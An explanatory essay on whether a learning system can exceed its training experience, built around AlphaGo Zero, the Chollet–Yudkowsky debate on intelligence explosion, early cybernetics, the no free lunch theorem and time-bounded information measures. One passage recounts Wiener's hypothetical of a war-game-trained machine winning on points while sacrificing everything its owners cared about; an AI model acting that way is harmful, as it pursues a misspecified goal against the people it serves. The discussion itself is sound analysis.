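# Whether a learning system can gain intelligence beyond its own training experience, and what AlphaGo Zero shows about it

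## What does it mean to go beyond one's training experience?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. When Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented it in October 2017, it already played better than any human, although it had trained only on games against itself. The same year, François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He argued that a mind cannot become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because its environment and upbringing limit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days.

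Others thought the example proved little, because Go is a fixed game. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists features that make Go easier for a computer: nothing happens by chance, both players see the whole board, and a game can be simulated and scored with little computation. Yudkowsky had already granted some of this in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), where he called Go a closed system and wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". The two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree about what it shows, partly because "beyond its own training experience" has at least four meanings and "intelligence" has three.

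### Learners, experience and self-play

A learning system, or learner, is a program that changes its own behaviour in response to what it processes. Its programmers write the procedure for making these changes, and training determines the outcome. In AlphaGo Zero, training changes a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead got its strength from engineers who drew on centuries of chess wisdom, according to Quanta Magazine (2018).

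Training experience includes more than training data, though everyday talk treats the two as the same. Training data are examples that a learner gets from outside. For the first AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, these were millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games. Training experience is everything a learner trains on, including games, answers or problems that it produced itself. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but its training experience included about 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days. A person playing a hundred games a day would need about 134 years to play that many.

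The training distribution is the range of situations a learner encounters in training and how often each occurs. When a program learns from its own games, this distribution changes as training proceeds. The network starts by playing randomly, so its early games are full of blunders, which become rare as its play improves.

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to good scores become more likely. Nobody shows it the right action. The two most important quantities are the policy and the value estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives notation for both in describing AlphaZero, a more general version of the program that also learned chess and its Japanese relative shogi. The policy is the rule by which the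 learner chooses actions. In a position $s$, it gives each possible move $a$ a probability, $p_a = \Pr(a \mid s)$. The value estimate $v$ is the learner's prediction of the final result from that position, $v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, where the result $z$ is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In a game without draws, a value estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a 90 percent chance of winning.

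In self-play, the learner plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, which keeps the games close. A beginner who plays only champions loses every time, so the scores don't show which moves were better.

The learner also needs a verifier, which determines whether an attempt succeeded. In Go, the verifier is the game's scoring rule, which a computer can apply instantly and without error. Proof checkers do the same job in mathematics, and test suites do it less perfectly in programming. Many tasks have no comparable verifier. The outcome of a diagnosis, for example, has to be observed in the patient, often much later, and no rule can generate it for a million imaginary patients overnight. Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* therefore seems too quick to suggest that an algorithm like AlphaGo Zero could teach itself investing, insurance claims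 or medical diagnosis, as "rule-based tasks where an outcome is known".

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, or passing. A player captures an opposing stone or connected group of stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player's score is the number of points their stones occupy and surround, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

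### Four readings of "beyond"

A claim that some learner went beyond its training experience could mean any of the following.

1. Beyond the human examples: the learner becomes better than the games, texts or demonstrations that people gave it.
2. Beyond the designers: the learner becomes better at the task than the people who built it.
3. Beyond the rules: the learner gains something that the rules of its task and its starting program did not already determine.
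4. Beyond the practised situations: the learner does well in kinds of situation that its training distribution did not include.

DeepMind's aim was closest to going beyond human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the program, that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable", and that AI research had long hoped to reach superhuman performance without it. AlphaGo Zero fits this reading a little awkwardly, because it received no human examples and so surpassed human play that it had never seen. A learner that first imitates people and then surpasses them is a different case, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

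Going beyond the designers is the easiest of the four if it only means outperforming them at the task, and it doesn't require learning. Deep Blue played chess at Kasparov's level, which none of its engineers could do, and a pocket calculator outperforms its designers at long division. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) sets a harder test, requiring a system to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered before. He includes the developer because a developer can work out a solution in advance and build it into the system. For example, a 1960s program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but Chollet argues that its programmer was the one who solved them, by working out the abstract form of the puzzles and writing the solution as code.

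The reading about rules depends on what "determine" means. The rules of Go determine which moves are best in every position. A program that followed every possible line of play to its end would find those moves, though no computer could finish the search. In the same way, AlphaGo Zero's starting program and the random numbers it drew determined every later step of its training. In this sense, no program running on its own has ever gone beyond what its starting point determined, and none will. But by the same standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem adds nothing to the axioms, and people don't usually talk about proofs that way. The alternative is to count something as new if nobody could have had it without working it out. Chollet leans toward the strict standard, at least for small games. In his view, a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possibility does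 not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty.

Going beyond the practised situations also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a system only has to handle a situation it hasn't met before. Almost every Go game soon reaches a position that has never occurred, so any competent Go program or human player would qualify. In the stronger sense, the situation must be of an unfamiliar kind. Chollet separates the two by asking whether the new situation comes from a "known distribution". New photographs of cats and dogs are a familiar kind of input for a classifier trained on many such photographs. For a Go program, an unfamiliar kind of situation might involve a larger board, a changed rule, or an opponent who plays in a way that no copy of the program ever did.

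On the most literal reading, AlphaGo Zero did not go beyond its training experience, because that experience consisted of the many games it played against itself, and it learned what it knew about good play from them. Two people who disagree about whether the program exceeded its experience may differ only on whether the self-played games count as experience.

The answer also depends on what counts as the learner. The recorded games of past masters are outside training data for a young Go player, but humanity as a whole produced them itself, through people playing one another. Yudkowsky draws on this distinction in the MIRI reply when he writes that human civilization taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play" and had no aliens to learn from. If he is right, a limit on one person with a given upbringing need not apply to the civilization that provides it. It remains open whether a single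 program is more like the person or the civilization.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

A 2007 survey, which Chollet discusses, summarized some seventy definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition combines skill, meaning how well a system does a given task, and range, meaning how many different tasks it can do or learn to do. Chollet proposes a third idea, skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

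Skill and range can come apart even in something as simple as predicting a coin, which is an example Yudkowsky works through in the MIRI reply. Take a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin does land heads 73 percent of the time, no rule can do better, and this one is right from the first flip. Laplace's rule of succession knows less at the start. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails it gives heads a probability of

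$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

on the next flip, which is one half before any flips and drifts toward whatever the coin's real frequency is. On the 0.73 coin it takes a couple of hundred flips to catch up. On a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time it soon does well, while the fixed rule stays badly wrong forever. So Laplace's rule has slightly less skill on one coin and far more range. A person has more range still: shown heads, tails, tails over and over, a person spots the pattern, and Laplace's rule only settles on one third. Yudkowsky puts AlphaGo Zero and human beings on the same scale, as learners of successively more general classes of problem.

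A learning method can also apply to more tasks than any one system trained with it. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. AlphaZero is a more general method than AlphaGo Zero, but it would be wrong to expect its chess network to play a sensible move in Go.

Chollet disagrees with people who judge AI by its victories because he cares about how efficiently a system learns. With unlimited training data, he argues, experimenters can give a system as much skill as they like. His example is a lookup table that stores an action for every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, uses the action from the nearest stored match. Given enough examples, he claims, such a table could master any video game without getting any better at learning. People tend to miss this because skill and learning ability go together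 in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have been good at learning. In Chollet's view, it is a mistake, though a natural one, to draw the same conclusion about a strong program.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as questions and answers, the answerer doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but agrees that efficiency is one manifestation of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, the interviewer asked whether something like an intelligence explosion could happen within a specific task, with AlphaGo as the example. Chollet answered that it was "probably possible to some extent", but he objected to treating intelligence as a property of a brain apart from a body and an environment.

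Even efficiency depends on what one counts. Yudkowsky counts time, and by that measure AlphaGo Zero looks astonishing, because in three days it surpassed what human players had taken centuries to learn. Chollet counts experience, and by that measure it looks less impressive, because those three days of self-play contained millions of games, far more than any one master has played. The comparison changes again if the human total includes every game people have ever played.

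## Why think a learner cannot exceed its experience?

The argument that a machine can't surpass its makers is much older than Chollet's essay. In its simplest form, it says that people design the machine and the machine does what they designed it to do, so any cleverness in its behaviour was theirs first. Chollet starts instead from what a mind needs from the world around it. The older argument is easier to answer, but the usual answer to it gives Chollet his starting point.

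### The machine and its designer

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early contributor to cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), treated the older argument as a problem in philosophy in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952). He wanted to know whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it, according to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the chapter of *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981) that reprints the article. A machine that wins by checking more moves than a person has time for would not settle the question, because it is only carrying out its designer's method faster.

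Ashby argued that a chess-playing machine can outplay its designer, provided that the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The finished player's design then comes partly from the person who built it and partly from the information it kept receiving from its environment. This concedes something to the critic, since the extra design still has to come from somewhere, even if not from the person.

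*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* also contains a later paper by Ashby, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, in which he explains how such a machine could work. He compares his critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running without violating the conservation of energy, because he only shovels the coal, and the burning coal turns the wheels.

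Ashby thought that intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because he saw problem solving as selecting from candidate answers, which are easy to generate. The equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ is one of roughly $2^{73}$ strings of its length. Yet he calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, the equation appears over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write it too, but lacks the ability to reject the false equations.

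A person can also choose something that then makes further choices. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Picking Green is a choice between two options, or one bit. That choice leads his secretary to pick out Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits.

Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, that worked on this principle. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, each with a needle. The machine kept changing its own connections until all four needles were stable in their central positions, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had not foreseen which combinations would work. The machine selected among them by testing for stability.

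A machine's search for a solution may take too long. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are $100^{1000}$ combinations, too many for any machine to try. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take little more than a day at one per second. Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes, and Ashby admitted that finding out where requires studying the particular problem. His argument therefore establishes that a machine can select more than its designer did, but not that it will solve any particular hard problem in a reasonable time. The designer also still decides what counts as a solution.

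### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer he had programmed could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than he could after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up measured features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules, a "sense of direction" that made the program press on toward a win, and a list of features that might matter. The program had to learn how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad. It could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful in the early stages of learning.

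Arthur Samuel's checkers program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as good, and learning could not change this. If he had reversed this preference, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that game.

The following year Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that checkers programs of this kind, which adjusted their own weights, could beat their programmers, and that people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in their strategy. He granted that the programs' list of features stayed fixed and that they played the endgame clumsily.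 But he argued that a machine could transcend some of its designers' limitations without being more intelligent than they were, if it acted faster than they could understand what it was doing.

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In a passage quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* makes it clearer that he was talking about intentions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. So his own program could learn to outplay him without contradicting his claim. In the give-away game, the program could be the better player even though Samuel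 was the only reason it was trying to capture pieces.

The two men therefore disagreed less about checkers than their language suggests. Wiener was discussing performance and control, while Samuel was discussing where a machine's purposes and procedures come from. Wiener's example of a danger assumes something like Samuel's view. He warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points under the rules of the exercise while sacrificing everything its owners cared about. Such a machine would be pursuing the wrong goal because people had given it that goal.

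Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. A reader who thinks that brains are physical mechanisms can accept the second option. This weakens Samuel's position, because people would then also produce only what heredity and experience put into them, and the maxim would no longer distinguish them from machines.

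The program did not have to be a great player to disprove the claim that a program can do no more than its author. One counterexample is enough, and a program that beats a mediocre author is a counterexample. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reviews the program's win over a player named Nealey with the help of Chinook, a much stronger later program, and identifies serious blunders by both sides.

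### Chollet's argument from the environment

Under Ashby's answer, experience may still limit a learner. If the environment is a learner's second designer, a learner in a poor environment may not become very intelligent, however good its program is. Chollet makes a similar argument in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which has also appeared with "implausibility" in the title.

In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes in the MIRI reply, Chollet begins with the no free lunch theorem, which he says implies that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

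To Chollet, the intelligent systems we know of seem to confirm this. A Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. He doubts that a newly made human brain, put into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain, he says, has built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. Upbringing matters too. He writes that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and can no longer acquire language after returning to civilisation.

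Chollet then argues that the environment is now the bottleneck. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Gifted people today have more to work with, but those with exceptional IQs still do not solve correspondingly exceptional problems or gain exceptional control over their lives. Chollet infers that mind, body and environment have to develop together, and that better brains alone would not help much, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output.

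Finally, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, tools and other people. In his view, civilisation as a whole may one day build an AI more intelligent than a person, but that AI could not build its own successor alone, just as a single human could not. Improvement would continue at the pace of civilisation, which he describes as roughly linear.

### The no free lunch theorem

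David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. Let $X$ be a finite set of candidate solutions and $Y$ a finite set of scores, and let a problem be any function $f$ that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm $a$ tries $m$ different candidates one after another, choosing each in the light of the scores so far, and ends up with a list of scores $d_m$. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list of scores,

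$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function $f$. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every algorithm does equally well. Choosing candidates at random is one of those algorithms, so nothing beats it on average.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on the condition "with equal weight". Yudkowsky shows why with coin flips. There are 16 possible sequences of four flips. Suppose that all 16 are equally likely and the first three flips come up heads. The two remaining sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, are equally likely, so the chance of another head is one half. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row. In such a world the past gives no information about the future, so no predictor can do better than guessing.

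Laplace's rule of succession, the method that estimates a coin's bias from the flips so far, distributes the weight differently. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, which gives a particular sequence with $M$ heads and $N$ tails the probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^M (1-\theta)^N \, d\theta = \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N+1)!}.$$

For four flips the two sets of weights compare as follows.

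| Sequences | How many | Weight of each, if all are equal | Weight of each under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads or all tails | 2 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Three of one side, one of the other | 8 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| Two of each | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |

Laplace's rule gives a weight of 1/5 to four heads in a row and 1/20 to three heads followed by a tail, so after three heads it gives another head a probability of 4/5. In exchange, it gives mixed sequences less weight than they would have if all sequences were weighted equally, and in that sense there is no free lunch.

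However, a learner that expects some regularity loses only a little if there is none, and gains enormously if there is some. If a thousand flips divide evenly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about one twenty-fifth of the probability that fair-coin guessing gives it. If all thousand flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, compared with 1 in $2^{1000}$ for fair-coin guessing.

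Yudkowsky extends the comparison to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could be generating a sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but it would learn any pattern that a short program can produce, and would do badly only in a universe without such patterns. The theorem is compatible with a learner that broad because it gives universes without such patterns as much weight as ours.

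The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was blunter in *Quickies*, a 2017 blog post. He called the theorem trivial because it concerns random instances of an optimization problem, and he thought its use in an argument about the limits of AI was a bad sign. He found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to what computer scientists require of an impossibility proof. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting runaway technological progress.

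Part of Chollet's point still holds, because every learner needs assumptions that suit its world, and these must come from a source such as evolution, a designer or earlier experience. But the theorem does not specify how narrow the assumptions must be. A learner could rely on a broad one, such as that the future resembles the past. Yudkowsky argues that people can function on the Moon, which none of their ancestors ever visited, because this assumption holds there as well as on Earth.

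In 2017 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew a stronger conclusion, which Scaruffi quotes in *Intelligence is not Artificial*: "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches." Hoel thinks that evolution makes a creature fitter for one environment by making it less fit for others. Real brains face trade-offs, because tissue and energy are limited. But the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that a gain in one real environment requires a loss in another, because the losses can all be in environments that never occur.

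### Octopuses, feral children and the bottleneck

The octopus example depends on whether experience can change a built-in expectation. In Yudkowsky's coin terms, a brain's control of its body might resemble the fixed rule that never moves from 0.73, or a Laplace learner that begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. The Laplace learner also starts at 0.73, but if the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, a thousand more flips bring its estimate down to about 0.13, and it keeps falling. Nobody has done the octopus experiment, so nobody knows which description fits the part of the brain that controls movement. Either way, Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

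The evidence from feral children seems stronger, because it concerns the growth of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky replies with an evolutionary argument that the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly without light in childhood, yet that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Light and human company were always present as humans evolved, so there was no selection for eyes and brains that could develop without them. The children therefore show that human brains need other people to develop, but not how much of the resulting intelligence came from those people. A machine with a different design may not have the same need. *How Smart Are Humans?* also uses feral humans to question something neither man examines, whether people are much more intelligent than animals in the first place. Advocates of an intelligence explosion usually take for granted that they are.

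Yudkowsky's best point about the bottleneck is that although everyone agrees a learner needs some experience to master a specific problem, it doesn't necessarily need a lot, or decades to get it. The modest record of very clever people also doesn't prove much about larger or faster minds, since all humans have nearly the same brain. The most gifted chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could.

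Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with more of Chollet's essay than Aaronson did. He accepts that intelligence alone is usually not what gave influential people their influence, but he disagrees with Chollet about the pace of progress. He thinks science speeds up because its results become tools for more science. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He also thinks that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would bring discoveries sooner. This weakens the claim that better brains would make little difference, but not the claim that brains need tools and surroundings to achieve anything.

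In a later post, Chollet describes the limit differently, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where past a certain point the ball is so nearly a sphere that more work hardly matters. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes the post and mostly rejects it. The bound limits how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill. Even a perfectly efficient learner could become more skilled with more experience, and the comparison doesn't show how close human intelligence already is to the bound.

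### Which readings the arguments would rule out

If a device can do no more than its designer, a game program cannot outplay the people who wrote it. Usually it could not surpass its human examples either, because the people who write game programs are seldom champions. Samuel's maxim is weaker: it allows a program to outplay both its author and the masters, and excludes only going beyond the rules, in the strict sense.

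If all possible worlds deserved equal weight, the no free lunch theorem would imply that no learner, including a person, could go beyond the situations it had practised, even in the weak sense of handling a new case of a familiar kind. The theorem has no bearing on whether a program can surpass human players at Go, which is one problem with one set of rules. Chollet's octopus example would rule out only the stronger sense, success in situations of an unfamiliar kind.

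The feral children are relevant to the human examples. AlphaGo Zero started without human games and passed human level, which should have been impossible if every learner needed a culture to teach it. This is why Yudkowsky found it a useful case. If the argument from civilisation is right, an AI cannot go beyond its designers when the task is to build a better AI and the designers include everyone whose knowledge went into the first one. If the bottleneck argument is right, a learner cannot go beyond what its environment offers. For a program that knows only Go, the environment is the rules and whatever opponents it meets, so the program could still reach any level of play up to the game's ceiling.

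## Can computation add knowledge that the data did not contain?

Information theory gives an exact form to the claim that a program cannot go beyond its rules and starting point. Samuel wrote that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in", but he gave no way to measure what goes in and what comes out. Two theorems use bits as the measure, and both imply that computing with information never increases it. People who accept the theorems can still disagree about whether bits of this kind are what a Go player gains by practising.

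### Two limits on computation

The first theorem belongs to Claude Shannon's theory of information, which treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely. Finding it takes three yes-or-no answers, so the uncertainty is three bits. A hint that eliminates half the boxes provides one bit. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits that $X$ provides about $W$. Let $W$ be what someone wants to know, $X$ the data they have about it, and $Y$ anything they compute from $X$ without looking at $W$ again. The data processing inequality is then

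$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

The proof adds up the information in $X$ and $Y$ together in two different orders:

$$I(X;W) + I(Y;W \mid X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W \mid Y),$$

where the bar means "for someone who already has". Since $Y$ comes from $X$ alone, it provides nothing further to someone who has $X$, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;W)$ is at most $I(X;W)$. In the example, no amount of thinking about the hint narrows the choice to fewer than four boxes.

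The second theorem concerns single objects and needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string of symbols $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program computes them. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for printing it is much shorter than the record itself. If $f$ is any procedure that a computer can carry out, then

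$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c.$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$, and $c$ is a small constant for the instructions that join two programs. A program can always print $f(x)$ by running the shortest program for $x$ and passing its output to the shortest program for $f$.

The second theorem applies to self-play. Let $x$ be the rules of Go together with the seed, a short number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. Let $f$ be the training program, which plays the games and adjusts the network. Then $f(x)$ is the trained network. Suppose the rules, the seed and the training program take up 100 kilobytes. A network of ten million numbers, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity is still only about 100 kilobytes, because running the program again with the same rules and seed would produce the same network. If the machine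 took its random choices from physical noise, the complexity could be higher, but the excess would describe the noise and not Go.

Shannon's measure gives an even lower figure, zero. Let $W$ be the result of perfect play from some position. The rules fix $W$, so it has only one possible value and there is no uncertainty to reduce. By this measure, neither five million practice games nor the trained network provides any information about $W$.

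In *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero*, Zhang, Chen and Peng (2018) tried to use Shannon's theory to derive an upper limit on the intelligence of Go players. They define "intelligence capacity" as the most information an agent can extract from its environment, and for Go they put it at $\log_2(361!)$, or about 2,552 bits. But 361! is the number of orders in which stones could fill the board's 361 points without captures. At best, its logarithm measures how much the record of one game could reveal to a reader who had no idea which moves to expect. A player needs good replies in all the games that might occur, and the number of bits in one game's record doesn't limit how much a player can know about those replies.

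### What the rules imply and what a player can use

Both theorems are correct, but they apply to Go in the same way as to noughts and crosses, since a short brute-force program would play either game perfectly. The program would finish almost at once for noughts and crosses, but Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. A computer examining a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time, so a perfect Go program counts as simple even if nobody could ever run it, and someone who has the program counts as already having all its moves.

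*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post dated 2025 (evidently an error for 2026), gives a similar example from mathematics. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs. A few lines of code could generate every possible string of symbols in turn and keep the ones that Lean accepts. Given enough time, this would produce every theorem that Lean can verify. The set of these theorems therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, although mathematicians would be unlikely to agree that a few lines of code contain the knowledge in their field.

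Philosophers met this problem before computers made it practical. People plainly learn from proofs, yet one definition of information implies that they can't. In the 1950s, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed that the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it excludes. The conclusion of a valid deduction is true in every situation in which the premises are true, so it excludes nothing that the premises don't already exclude. For example, "Ann or Ben has the key" and "Ann does not have it" together exclude every possibility in which Ben lacks the key, so concluding that Ben has it adds no information. Around 1970, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this conflict the "scandal of deduction", echoing an older remark that induction was the scandal of philosophy.

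Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. A statement in predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", amounts to a list of descriptions of how the world might be. Some of these descriptions contradict themselves, but it may take a long derivation to show this. Depth information excludes all the self-contradictory descriptions, while surface information excludes only those already shown to be contradictory. A proof exposes further contradictions, so it increases surface information but leaves depth information unchanged. A systematic search would eventually find every such contradiction, but no mechanical procedure can decide for every description whether it contains one, because a contradiction not yet found may still turn up later. There is therefore no general method for calculating depth information.

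The distinction does not cover simpler arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not". These can be tested mechanically by checking every combination of true and false, and by Hintikka's measure such deductions add nothing. But an argument about 100 separate facts has $2^{100}$ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all such arguments. The conclusion is informative here because of the time it takes to reach, and the same is true of the best move in Go.

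A critic can still argue that, by the strict standard, AlphaGo Zero added nothing to the rules, but that claim doesn't predict how well it plays. A person who knows only the rules has the same information, in this sense, as a program that has trained on them, yet the program wins every game.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Measuring the difference between the two players requires a definition of information that accounts for computing time. In January 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed one, called epiplexity. It builds on an older idea, the two-part description. A sender can transmit a large dataset compactly by first sending a model that captures its regularities and then whatever the model fails to predict. A longer model may predict better but takes more space to send, so the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

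The new element is a time limit. Let $X$ be the data, regarded as a random draw of $n$ bits, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of all programs that can, within $T(n)$ steps, both generate such data and give the probability $P(x)$ of any particular outcome $x$. The best model is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to pick out the actual data for someone who has the model. For example, an outcome to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. The two parts of the shortest description then have separate names:

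$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with time $T$ can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the information that remains unpredictable to that observer. A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of a million bits, because the best model is a very short program that gives every sequence the same probability. The alternating sequence 010101… is low in both. High epiplexity requires data whose regularities take a long program to describe.

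For an observer with unlimited time, the shortest description of perfect Go is the brute-force program, so the epiplexity is low. An observer who has to move within a minute cannot use that program, and the best one available may be a network of many megabytes. An observer with enough time to repeat AlphaGo Zero's whole training could use the training program as a short description. The structure in the trained network is therefore new only to observers with less computing time than the training took, which includes every human player.

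The clearest proof that computation can increase time-bounded information concerns randomness. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. No program whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length can distinguish the output from true coin flips, except with a tiny advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. By Shannon's measure the output contains $k$ bits, the same as the seed. For observers with this limit on their time, Finzi's group proved that the entropy is greater than

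$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k),$$

or nearly the full $n$ bits. A deterministic procedure has produced far more unpredictability than it started with, which Shannon's theory rules out for observers with unlimited time. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. However, the same group proved that the output has almost no epiplexity. The theorem shows that computation can create information that looks random, and a Go player needs structure.

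### Reading structure from a training curve

The evidence about structure comes mainly from experiments. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the group restricted the search to neural networks and estimated how much each network learned. In the simpler of their two methods, a network goes through the data once, and the experimenter records its prediction error, or loss, on each batch before training on that batch. The loss is the number of bits the batch would take up if compressed with the network's current predictions. A recipient with the same untrained network could decode the first batch, train on it, decode the second, and so on, ending up with the same trained network.

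The whole message describes the data as well as the network, so the estimate subtracts the bits that the data would still need with the finished network. With $Z_i$ for batch $i$, $P_i$ for the network just before it, and $P_M$ for the network after all $M$ batches, this gives

$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right),$$

which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per symbol to 0.4 over the first million symbols and then stays there, the estimate is 300,000 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it falls at once, so both give a small area. A large area requires a long, slow improvement.

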